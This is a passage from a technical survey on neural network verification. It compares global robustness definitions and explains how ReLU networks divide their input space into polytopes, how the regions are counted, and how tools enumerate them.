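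A threshold that some input reaches may still be too high for realistic data. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report their bounds as percentages of the largest margin that any input can reach. For one digit classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the bound averages between 49% and 59%, while the most confident image in the dataset averages only 30% across the classes, so a typical guarantee of this kind covers none of the images in the dataset.

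### Requiring confidence on both sides, or abstaining

The 2024 softmax definition is asymmetric, because only one of the two inputs has to be confident. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric variant:

for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

They give the example of a dog picture that the network labels "dog" with 95% confidence. After a few pixels change, the network labels the picture "cat" with 60% confidence. This violates the asymmetric definition. They argue that the mistake does no harm if the operator rejects every answer below 80% confidence anyway, and the symmetric definition with τ = 0.8 permits it. A network that satisfies the asymmetric definition also satisfies the symmetric one at the same threshold or any higher one, but the converse is false.

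The symmetric version halves the margin needed in the running example. If two inputs have different labels and both have margins above ε, their outputs differ by more than 2ε, so the inputs must be more than ε apart. For ε = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.525. Inputs below this threshold make up 7.5% of the box instead of 15%.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had earlier reached nearly the same condition by giving the classifier an extra output ⊥, which means that it abstains:

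for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′), or at least one of them is ⊥

The network computes a score for ⊥ from the other scores. Let sᵢ be the score of class i, Kᵢ an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant, j the top class and r a radius. The score of ⊥ is the largest value of sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r over all classes i other than j. This assumes the worst case, in which the top score falls and a competitor rises as fast as their Lipschitz bounds permit. If the top score exceeds that value, no other class can overtake it within radius r, and the network gives its usual answer.

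A radius of r = ε/2 is enough. Suppose x and x′ are at most ε apart and the network abstains on neither. Each input's label then holds everywhere within ε/2 of it, including at the midpoint between x and x′, so the two labels must agree. In the running example, the Lipschitz constants are 2 for "high" and 0 for "low", so the network abstains wherever the margin is at most ε. These are exactly the inputs that the symmetric definition treats as unconfident. With r = ε, the network would abstain wherever the margin is at most 2ε, which matches the asymmetric definition.

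Any classifier can become globally robust in this sense if it keeps its answers in a region where they are stable and abstains, answering ⊥, everywhere else. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes this construction for a general classifier. A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so Leino and colleagues judge their networks by verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that receive the correct label and not ⊥.

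### What each definition leaves unprotected

The table gives the smallest thresholds for the running example with ε = 0.1. "Unconfident" means at or below the threshold, though under the margin definition a tie at the threshold can matter, as explained above.

| Definition | Threshold | Label changes it permits within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin, for every class | margin 0.2 | from one unconfident answer to another |
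| Asymmetric softmax | confidence 0.55 | from one unconfident answer to another |
| Symmetric softmax | confidence 0.525 | any change with an unconfident answer on at least one side |
| Abstaining, with r = ε/2 | abstains up to margin 0.1 | from a label to ⊥, or from ⊥ to a label |

The symmetric definition allows a confident answer to become an unconfident wrong one. The shift from (0.575, 0) to (0.475, 0) lowers the output from 1.15 to 0.95, which turns a confident "high" into an unconfident "low". This is acceptable if someone reviews unconfident answers or the system replaces them with a safe default. If the system always acts on the top label, the symmetric guarantee does not protect it from this error.

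The reverse change is harder to deal with. Suppose the network correctly but unconfidently labels the original input (0.475, 0) "low". An attacker who shifts it to (0.575, 0) gets a confident "high". Review does not catch this, because the operator sees only the altered input and its confident answer. Abstaining with r = ε/2 has the same weakness. The asymmetric definition rules out this change, because it applies to every pair in both orders and one of these two inputs is confident. That is a good reason to prefer it where an attacker can choose the inputs, even though fewer networks satisfy it.

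All of the definitions allow a small change to the input to make a confident answer unconfident without changing the label. An attacker could use such changes to overload the people who review unconfident answers.

### Confident mistakes

A network can be confident and wrong, so global robustness as defined here does not measure accuracy. If we swap the labels "high" and "low" in the running example, every right answer becomes wrong, yet the network passes the same tests with the same thresholds, apart from ties. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the boundary where the network changes its answer from the one where the true class changes. The definitions above constrain only the first.

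Calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy, does not close this gap. In a well-calibrated network, for example, about 90% of answers with confidence near 0.9 are correct. This is an average over some source of data, whereas the robustness proof covers every input in the box. Athavale and colleagues (2024) treated calibration as a separate problem.

The reply to the objection is that a robustness proof extends accuracy measurements from test images to the images around them. If the network labels a test image correctly, with a confidence above the threshold of an asymmetric proof, it gives the same label to every image within ε. That label is correct as long as changes of this size do not alter the true class. The operator gets this guarantee for each new input by running the network once, instead of doing slow local verification. However, if the network is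 confidently wrong about an image, it is also wrong about every image within ε that has the same true class.

The choice of ε also affects accuracy. If two inputs within ε of each other truly belong to different classes, a network that is confident about both and satisfies the symmetric definition must be wrong about one of them. An engineer therefore has to choose an ε smaller than any input change that alters the true class, or accept that the network will be unconfident wherever the class changes.

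## How does a ReLU network divide its input space into polytopes?

A global property covers infinitely many inputs, but a network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, where a pattern specifies which neurons are active. The inputs in a box that share a pattern form a polytope, and on that polytope the network is affine, meaning it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A question about the whole box therefore splits into finitely many questions about affine functions, and linear programming can answer many of these questions.

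### From neurons to polytopes

A first-layer neuron has the weighted input w·x + b, where w is its list of weights, b is its bias, and w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching input. The points x where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and this hyperplane cuts the input space into two halfspaces. The neuron is active on the side where w·x + b is above 0 and inactive on the other.

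An activation pattern selects one of two halfspaces for every neuron, and the inputs with that pattern form the intersection of the selected halfspaces. The bounds of the box add two inequalities per input variable, and the result is a polytope. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) writes this polytope as a list of inequalities in one standard form, where an active neuron contributes −w·x ≤ b and an inactive one contributes w·x ≤ −b.

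These inequalities allow equality, so neighbouring polytopes share a boundary. Because the network is continuous, the affine functions on both sides give the same output there.

Some activation patterns match no input because their halfspaces have no point in common. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs and three neurons. The neurons' three lines divide the plane into seven regions, one for each of the eight possible patterns except the one in which all three neurons are inactive.

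### One affine function per polytope

Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its weighted input through or replaces it by 0. We can write this as multiplication by a mask, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and biases b₁, b₂, b₃, this gives

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

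Multiplying out gives f(x) = Ax + a, with

- A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
- a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each additional layer adds one mask and one weight matrix to the product. If the network has a single output, A has one row, which is the gradient of f on that polytope.

The same calculation works for deeper layers. Where the first layer's mask is D₁, the weighted inputs of the second layer are W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂, which is again affine in x. Each second-layer neuron therefore adds one linear inequality, and the inputs that share an activation pattern across all layers form a polytope.

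### The running example, region by region

The example network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases. The rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1). Its two hyperplanes are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and cut it into four triangles. In the top triangle, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so the mask D₁ has diagonal (1, 0). Then W₂D₁ = (1, 0) and A = (1, 0)W₁ = (1, 1), so f(x) = x₁ + x₂ there.

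| Triangle | Inequalities | Active neurons | f(x) | Gradient | Range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | both | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | [0, 2] |
| Top | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | first | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | [0, 2] |
| Bottom | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | second | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | [0, 2] |
| Left | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Solving one linear program per triangle gives the maximum of f. In the right triangle, the program maximises 2x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and the bounds of the box. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and 2x₁ equals 0, 2 and 2 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the maximum here is 2. The other three programs return 2, 2 and 0, so f is at most 2 on the whole box.

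The tightest relaxation in the first section gave only an upper bound of 3, because it covers both states of each unstable neuron at once. Inside a triangle, no neuron is unstable. On the original box [0, 1] × [0, 1], where the zonotope of Athavale and colleagues also gives a bound of 3, two linear programs are enough, because the first neuron is inactive only at (0, 0) and so only the right and top polytopes have any area.

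The list of inequalities is usually longer than necessary. The right triangle has six, two from the neurons and four from the box, but a triangle needs only three. To test whether x₂ ≤ 1 is redundant, Woods and colleagues' method maximises x₂ under the other five inequalities. The maximum is 1, so those five imply x₂ ≤ 1 and we can delete it. Woods and colleagues use the shortened lists to explain decisions. For the input (0.8, 0.1), which the network labels "high", the explanation would be that x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁. Every input in the box that meets this description gets the same label.

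### Global properties from the four gradients

The slopes in x₁ are 2, 1, 1 and 0. None of them is negative, so the network is monotone in x₁. The slopes in x₂ are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so monotonicity fails throughout the bottom triangle, where the slope is −1.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes on any triangle. The sums are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the constant is 2, as stated earlier. Multiplying bounds for the separate layers gives a looser upper bound of 4. Froese and colleagues state the rule for other ways of measuring distance. With Euclidean distance, for example, the constant is the largest Euclidean length of any gradient, which is also 2 here.

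The partition also includes the effect of the neuron 100·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5), which could not be detected with the local proofs in the first section. Its line x₁ = −0.5 cuts through the left, top and bottom triangles. Where x₁ < −0.5, the gradients are (−100, 0), (−99, 1) and (−99, −1), so the modified network is not monotone in x₁.

The matrix formula gives a gradient even for patterns that no input has and patterns that occur only on a set without interior, such as a single point. We have to leave these gradients out because they may be steeper than any slope of the actual network.

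### Why deeper boundaries bend

Suppose that the example gains a second hidden layer with one neuron, whose weighted input is f(x) − 1. It switches where f(x) = 1, which is a different line in each triangle:

- In the right triangle, it is x₁ = 0.5.
- In the top triangle, it is x₁ + x₂ = 1.
- In the bottom triangle, it is x₁ − x₂ = 1.
- In the left triangle, f is 0, so the neuron is always inactive and has no boundary.

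The three pieces join into one bent line from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) to (0, −1). Both bends lie on the diagonals, where a first-layer neuron switches. That neuron contributes to the new neuron's weighted input on only one side of its diagonal, so the slopes change there. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a deeper neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. This bent line is also the decision boundary between "high" and "low" from the earlier sections.

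The new boundary cuts three of the triangles in two, so the box now has seven polytopes. No input produces the eighth pattern, in which only the new neuron is active, because that neuron's weighted input is −1 wherever both first-layer neurons are inactive. Huchette and colleagues point out that earlier layers limit deeper ones more generally. In the top triangle, only one first-layer neuron is active, so whatever a second-layer neuron computes there depends only on x₁ + x₂. All second-layer boundaries in that triangle would therefore be parallel, however many neurons we added.

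Deeper boundaries vary in how many polytopes they cut. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) includes a drawing of one bent line that splits all six regions of the first layer. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network whose ten first-layer neurons divide a square into 20 polytopes. Its five second-layer neurons raise the number only to 41, because many of their boundaries do not cross a given polytope.

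The boundary of a neuron in a deeper layer can also have separate pieces. In an example from *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the neuron's weighted input is 4·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(1 − x₁) − 3. This is 0 at x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = 0.5, and the neuron is inactive between these points and active outside them.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays in the set. Hanin and Rolnick call these sets activation regions. They reserve "linear region" for a connected area where the gradient is constant, which may combine several activation regions and need not be convex. For example, suppose the new neuron computes ReLU(1 − f(x)) and supplies the network's only output. The output is then 0 wherever f(x) ≥ 1, an area that contains (0.1, 0.95) and (0.1, −0.95) but not the point (0.1, 0) between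 them. The smaller, convex activation regions are more useful for verification because linear programs require convex sets. In this report, "linear region" therefore means the set of inputs with one activation pattern, as Huchette and colleagues also define it.

### The general procedure

Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the partition layer by layer and then checks the property on each piece:

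1. Start with the input box as the only region and write the first layer's weighted inputs as affine functions of x.
2. Split every region along the hyperplanes of the current layer's neurons. Use a linear program to test whether each piece has an interior, and discard the pieces that have none.
3. On each remaining piece, set the outputs of inactive neurons to 0 and apply the next layer's weights and biases. This gives the next layer's weighted inputs as affine functions of x.
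4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no hidden layer is left. Every region R then has its own formula f(x) = Ax + a.
5. For every region R and every inequality v·y ≤ u that an acceptable output y must satisfy, maximise v·(Ax + a) over R. The property holds exactly when no maximum exceeds u.

A precondition on the inputs adds inequalities to each region. For the earlier property "whenever x₁ ≥ 0.5, the output is at least 1", the added inequality is x₁ ≥ 0.5. No point in the left triangle satisfies it, and the minimum of f over the part of each other triangle that does is 1, so the property holds.

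Some requirements need only one of several inequalities to hold at each input. For example, "the network never chooses class 3" means that at every input some other class has a higher score, and that class may vary from input to input. It is easier to check such a requirement by searching for a violation, which here is an input where class 3 scores at least as high as every other class. These inequalities must all hold at once, so one linear program per region can determine whether such an input exists.

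The procedure is sound because the regions cover the whole box and f equals its affine formula exactly on each one. Discarding pieces without an interior leaves no gaps, since every point in them also lies on the boundary of a remaining region. The procedure is also complete because there are finitely many regions, and if the maximum over any region exceeds u, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Both arguments assume exact arithmetic, so an implementation that rounds needs additional safeguards.

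The branch-and-bound proof in the first section needed only three parts because a relaxation settled the bottom and left triangles together. Listing every region gives up this saving, but the list does not depend on the property being checked. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) note in *DISCO Verification* that a user can compute the list once and then check many properties, with the regions divided among processors. The next section is about whether the list is short enough to compute.

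### Properties that compare two inputs

A two-execution property relates f(x) to f(x′), and the two inputs may lie in different regions. If x lies in R and x′ in R′, then f(x) = Ax + a and f(x′) = A′x′ + a′. Both formulas are affine in the combined variables (x, x′), so with m regions, each of the m² ordered pairs requires its own linear program, with twice as many variables as the program for a single region. Each pair of regions corresponds to one region of the network that runs two copies of f side by side, a construction that Athavale and colleagues call self-composition.

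The example has 16 ordered pairs of triangles. For each pair, we maximise f(x) − f(x′) to find how much the output can change when each input moves by at most 0.1. With x in the right triangle and x′ in the top one, the objective is 2x₁ − x′₁ − x′₂, subject to the inequalities of both triangles and −0.1 ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ 0.1 for each i. The maximum is 0.2, as it is for every other pair with x outside the left triangle. For the four pairs with x inside the left triangle, the maximum is 0. The earlier stability bound of δ = 0.2 for ε = 0.1 is therefore the smallest possible.

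We can skip pairs of regions that are more than ε apart. This doesn't help in the example, because all four triangles meet at the origin, but it can remove many pairs when there are many small regions.

A single pair of polytopes can be enough to verify fairness. In the earlier example, where x₂ is a protected attribute with the values −1 and 1, every input (x₁, 1) lies in the top triangle and every input (x₁, −1) lies in the bottom one. Both triangles' formulas give x₁ + 1 for these inputs, so the network is fair.

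Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds also compare two inputs, but verifying them does not require checking pairs of regions. If they hold on every region, they hold on the whole box, just as they do if they hold on smaller boxes that cover it. It is therefore enough to check the gradient in each region.

The margin-based robustness of the previous section does require pairs. For the label "high", each program maximises f(x) − 1, subject to f(x) ≥ 1, f(x′) ≤ 1 and the inputs being within ε of each other. The largest result for ε = 0.1 is 0.2, the bound found earlier. With more than two classes, we also split each region by the winning class, which adds only linear inequalities.

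A softmax threshold is harder, because the confidence is not an affine function even within one region. Class c has a confidence above τ exactly when

the sum of e^(sⱼ − s_c) over all other classes j is less than 1/τ − 1

Within a single region, the exponents are affine in x, so the left side is convex in x and the inputs that meet the condition form a convex set. Searching for a violation then requires solving a convex program, rather than a linear one, for each pair of regions and each pair of classes.

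Some questions about softmax do not become convex in this way. Xu and colleagues look for the lowest probability of a class on each polytope and argue that a convex solver is guaranteed to find it. But this requires maximising a convex function, and convex solvers minimise them. The maximum lies at some corner of the polytope, and a solver may stop at the wrong one.

### Which architectures have such a partition

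The derivation works for any network built from finitely many affine operations and functions that are affine in pieces:

- **Convolution** is a matrix multiplication in which many weights are 0 and others repeat. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, include it along with average pooling and batch normalisation, which rescales each value by fixed amounts once training is over.
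- **Skip connections**, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer, add one affine function to another.
- **Leaky ReLU** multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. The hyperplanes stay where they are, and the mask contains that constant instead of 0. With a constant of 0.1, f would equal 0.2x₁ in the left triangle.
- **Max pooling** outputs the largest value in a small window. The pattern has to record which value is largest. For a window of four values there are four cases, each given by three linear inequalities.

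Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, do not divide their input space this way. The slope of these functions changes continuously, so a neuron that depends on the input is not affine on any polytope with an interior. Approximating the curve with short straight pieces would produce polytopes, but the proof would apply to the original network only if it also bounded the approximation error. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) notes that most branch-and-bound methods for ReLU networks do not carry over directly to other functions.

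Softmax attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, is not piecewise affine, because it computes scores by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input and then converts the scores into weights with exponentials and a division. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) identifies the division as a long-standing obstacle to analysing transformers through linear regions. Replacing the softmax with a rule that selects the item with the highest score would not be enough to divide the input space into polytopes, because the boundaries would lie where two products of input-dependent vectors are equal, and these boundaries are generally curved.

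## How many polytopes are there, and can they all be visited?

The procedure in the previous section solves at least one linear program per linear region, so its running time depends on the number of regions. That number depends more on how many inputs the network has than on how many neurons. With two or three inputs, a computer can list all the regions of a network with thousands of neurons. With hundreds of inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons can have more than 10³⁰ regions.

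### One hidden layer

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer defines one line. Suppose we add a line to n − 1 existing ones. The new line crosses each old one at most once, so the old lines cut it into at most n pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the new line adds at most n regions. Two lines therefore give at most 4 regions and three lines at most 7, as in the examples of the previous section.

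Thomas Zaslavsky proved the general formula in 1975. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes produce at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of n objects. Hyperplanes in general position, which means roughly that none are parallel and no more than d of them meet at a point, reach this maximum.

| Neurons in the layer | Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
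|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 211 |
| 21 | 3 | 1,562 |
| 50 | 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 100 | 784 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last row is for images of 28 × 28 pixels. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is the number of possible activation patterns. All of them can occur if no neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of the others, because we can then choose an input that gives the 100 neurons any weighted inputs we like. Some patterns may occur only outside the box of valid images, but usually far too many remain to list. Visiting 2¹⁰⁰ regions at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

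With few inputs, actual counts are often well below the maximum because some lines miss the box or cross outside it. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 neurons that has 91 polytopes in its box, out of a possible 211. Without biases, it would have at most 40, because all 20 lines would pass through the origin.

### Deeper networks: the worst case and the typical case

The second layer's weighted inputs are affine on each region of the first, so the second layer can split each of these regions into at most as many pieces as Zaslavsky's formula allows. The same applies to every later layer. For a fixed d, the formula grows like nᵈ, so an ℓ-layer network with n neurons in each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) regions. This is polynomial in the width n, but the exponent grows with both the depth and the number of inputs.

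The bound can be far too high. The network in the previous section, with layers of ten and then five neurons, has 41 polytopes, but the bound is 56 × 16 = 896.

Some networks do have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. Montúfar and colleagues (2014) constructed such networks in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* by making each layer fold its input space onto itself. With one input, two neurons are enough for a fold:

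t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Two ReLU neurons can compute the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives four linear pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces from only 20 neurons. A single layer of 20 neurons with one input gives at most 21 pieces. With several inputs, each layer can apply the function to every input separately, which multiplies the counts. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* summarises the result that the number of regions can grow exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers if every hidden layer is wider than the input.

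Ordinary networks do not fold this neatly. Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 paper on activation patterns shows that a network with random weights and biases has, on average, at most (T·N)ᵈ/d! regions in a box of fixed size, where N is the total number of neurons and N ≥ d. The exponent does not depend on depth. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' weighted inputs change with x and on how widely the biases are spread. Folding makes the slopes very steep (in the ten-layer example, the output has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024 on every piece). In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the number of regions stayed close to this bound during training, even in networks trained to memorise random labels.

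The table compares these results for a network with the dimensions of ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

| Estimate | Regions |
|---|---|
| All activation patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Zaslavsky's formula applied layer by layer | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| A network built to fold each input ten times per layer | 10³⁰ |
| Average bound for random networks, with T = 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

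Only the last number is small enough to list, and it is an average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

### What counts as a region, and how hard it is to count them

Published counts are not always comparable, because the definition of "linear region" varies. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature. Two depend on the activation patterns, and the other four depend only on the function the network computes. The table applies these definitions to a six-neuron network from their paper and to the network from the previous section whose output is ReLU(1 − f(x)), where f is the running example.

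| Definition | Six-neuron network | ReLU(1 − f(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region: all inputs with one pattern | 7 | 7 |
| Proper activation region: the same, but only if it has an interior | 5 | 7 |
| Convex region: the fewest convex pieces, fitting face to face, on which the function is affine | 4 | 7 |
| Open connected region: a largest connected open set on which the function is affine | 3 | 5 |
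| Closed connected region: the same for closed sets with an interior | 3 | 5 |
| Affine region: a largest set with an interior on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 | 5 |

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never increase from one row to the next. For ReLU(1 − f(x)), the count drops from 7 to 5 because three neighbouring polytopes with output 0 merge once regions need not be convex. Confusing the different definitions of a region has led to small errors in published work. For example, one published algorithm for listing closed connected regions does not produce them, though a minor change makes it list open connected regions correctly. Verifiers visit proper activation regions, so the counts below refer to those unless stated otherwise.

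Knowing the number of regions before listing them would be useful, but Stargalla and colleagues show that counting them is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. Their proof turns any set of hyperplanes through the origin into a network. They pick a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes, orient each neuron so that it is active at that point, and add up the neurons' outputs. The network then has exactly one region for each cell between the hyperplanes, and counting those cells was already known to be #P-hard. The running example is a network of this type, with both neurons active at (1, 0), and it has four regions under every definition.

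For two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function is affine on the whole space. Under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor.

The practical way to find out whether a network has too many polytopes to list is to start listing them. Tools do this either by passing the input set through the network and splitting it along the way, or by starting in one polytope and moving into its neighbours.

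### Splitting the input set on its way through the network

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of the procedure in the previous section that handles one neuron at a time. The algorithm determines whether the neuron's weighted input can be positive, negative or both on the current set, and splits the set only if both are possible. When a set reaches the output, the algorithm checks whether it contains a forbidden output. If it does, the algorithm stops and reports a violation. Otherwise, it goes back to an unfinished set.

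Each set that reaches the output corresponds to one path, meaning one activation pattern. In the running example, the first neuron splits the box in two and the second splits each half again, producing the four triangles. Girard-Satabin and colleagues' DISCO also works neuron by neuron, but it lists all the regions before checking the property.

Applying a matrix to a polytope given by inequalities is slow in high dimensions, so Bak and colleagues use star sets. A star set consists of all points c + Gα, where α ranges over a polytope P. Applying a layer changes the vector c and the matrix G, while P changes only when a split adds one inequality to it. P always describes a set of network inputs, so at the end of a path it is the linear region. For ACAS Xu, P has only five variables, even though each layer has 50 neurons.

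Most of the running time goes into finding out which signs each weighted input can take. The simple method solves two linear programs per neuron and set, one for the minimum of the weighted input and one for the maximum. With N neurons and m paths, that is at most 2Nm programs. Bak and colleagues reduce the number in several ways:

- They store one concrete point of each set. If the neuron is active there, only the minimum is still unknown, so one program is enough.
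- They keep a zonotope around each set. Its bounds require only sums, and if they already exclude one sign, no program is needed.
- They compute the bounds for a whole layer before splitting. A neuron that is stable on a set is also stable on both halves, so its bounds need not be computed again.
- After each split they shrink the zonotope using the new inequality alone. Using all inequalities gives a tighter zonotope but takes two programs per input, which made the tool slower on ACAS Xu.

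Searching one path to the end before starting the next finds violations earlier than processing all sets layer by layer, and it needs less memory. When the property holds, both orders take about the same time because they visit the same paths.

Bak and colleagues tested the tool on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of ten minutes each. The layer-by-layer search solved about 90 and the path-by-path search about 120. Using the stored points and zonotopes raised the number to about 145. With all improvements and 12 parallel threads on a laptop, the tool solved all 180.

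Two further queries show how many regions a network can have. For property 9, the tool visited 338,600 paths in 88 seconds, while an earlier implementation took 12,576 seconds for the same paths. The simple method could need up to 203 million linear programs to visit them. Property 7 covers the entire input space. The tool explored hundreds of millions of paths in 5,948 seconds, then stopped because it found a violation, so even this run did not list every region of an ACAS Xu network.

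Visiting every path is unnecessary when the property holds by a wide margin. Neurify, a verifier based on relaxations, was much faster than path enumeration on property 1, because the output stays far enough from its limit for a coarse bound to prove the property. It also found the violation of property 7 in 804 seconds. On property 9, where coarse bounds are not enough, Neurify took 393 seconds and path enumeration took 88.

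### Crossing from one polytope to the next

Xu and colleagues' traversal method starts from a single input. For a network with one hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Compute the activation pattern of the starting input and put it in a queue.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue and flip one neuron at a time between active and inactive.
3. For each new pattern, use a linear program to check whether any input in the box has it.
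4. If so, the pattern belongs to a neighbouring polytope. Check the property there and add the pattern to the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the running example, a search from (0.8, 0.1) starts in the right triangle, where both neurons are active. Flipping the first neuron leads to the bottom triangle, and flipping the second leads to the top one. From either, one more flip reaches the left triangle. Three linear programs are enough because the method records every pattern it has checked.

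This search cannot miss a polytope. Suppose that R and R′ are two polytopes whose patterns differ in K neurons, and that flipping any one of these neurons in R's pattern gives a pattern that no input has. Then none of these neurons' K inequalities restricts R, so we can delete them all without changing R. The remaining inequalities also hold on R′, so R would contain R′, which is impossible for two different polytopes with interiors. At least one flip must therefore lead to a polytope whose pattern differs from that of R′ in only K − 1 neurons. Repeating this argument leads to R′.

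With N neurons and m polytopes, the method needs at most about Nm linear programs. Xu and colleagues first test which hyperplanes cross the box and then flip only those neurons, which avoids most of the work when the box is small. For example, a small part of the box of their 20-neuron network had only eight polytopes to visit.

Deeper networks need a nested search, because flipping a first-layer neuron changes the equations of all later neurons and bends their boundaries. The method moves between the first layer's polytopes and, inside each one, searches the second layer's polytopes, and so on through the later layers.

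Traversal is well suited to questions about one input, such as the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The search moves outward from the input, and each label change it finds limits how much farther it has to go. Xu and colleagues also argue that set-splitting methods can begin their analysis only after the whole set has passed through the network. This is not true of Bak and colleagues' path-by-path search, which checks each path as soon as it is complete.

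Xu and colleagues tested the method on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. For the classifier, they searched only small neighbourhoods around 50 images. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, 11 of the images were not robust. With changes of up to 0.05, the search sometimes visited more than 10,000 polytopes before it found the first image with a different label. The box of all possible images would contain far more polytopes.

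### How far full enumeration gets

The newest traversal tool is *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), built to prove that a controlled system returns to its resting state. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. *Hyperlyve* trains a ReLU network to be such a function, then checks these conditions on every polytope. A failed check produces a counterexample for further training.

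Hyperlyve crosses from polytope to polytope within each layer. Searches inside different first-layer polytopes are independent once those polytopes have been found, so many processors can work at once without sharing a queue. Hyperlyve also handles hyperplanes that are not in general position. Most earlier tools assume that no more than d hyperplanes meet at a point in d dimensions, but many boundaries of a Lyapunov network pass through the resting state. In one example with eight neurons and two inputs, Hyperlyve found 16 regions, the number that eight lines through a single point produce. Yarbrough and colleagues report that it lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools.

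No single number of neurons marks the limit of enumeration. Woods and colleagues wrote in 2026 that listing all regions is generally infeasible even for small networks, but they also cite a parallel algorithm that handles thousands of neurons. Both statements can be true, because the number of inputs makes such a large difference. Bak and colleagues' run on property 7 allows a rough estimate. At least 200 million paths in 5,948 seconds is about 34,000 per second, or 3 billion per day. If a network has Nᵈ/d! regions, which is the average bound for random networks with T = 1, the largest network that such a tool could list in a day is:

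| Inputs that vary | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77,000 |
| 3 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 40 |

Visiting every region of a network with up to 31 neurons is feasible, however many inputs it has, because it has at most 2³¹ patterns. By the same estimate, visiting all the regions of an ACAS Xu network would take about a week. The figures for large networks are optimistic because each region requires more work in a larger network. A trained network can also have many more or fewer regions than the formula predicts.

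Faster tools raise these limits only a little. A tool 1,000 times faster could handle about four times as many neurons for a network with five inputs, but only twice as many for one with ten. There may be no method that does much better than enumeration in the worst case, as the next section explains. Many actual queries are easier, and a verifier can often deal with many polytopes at once.

### Cutting along the neurons' boundaries

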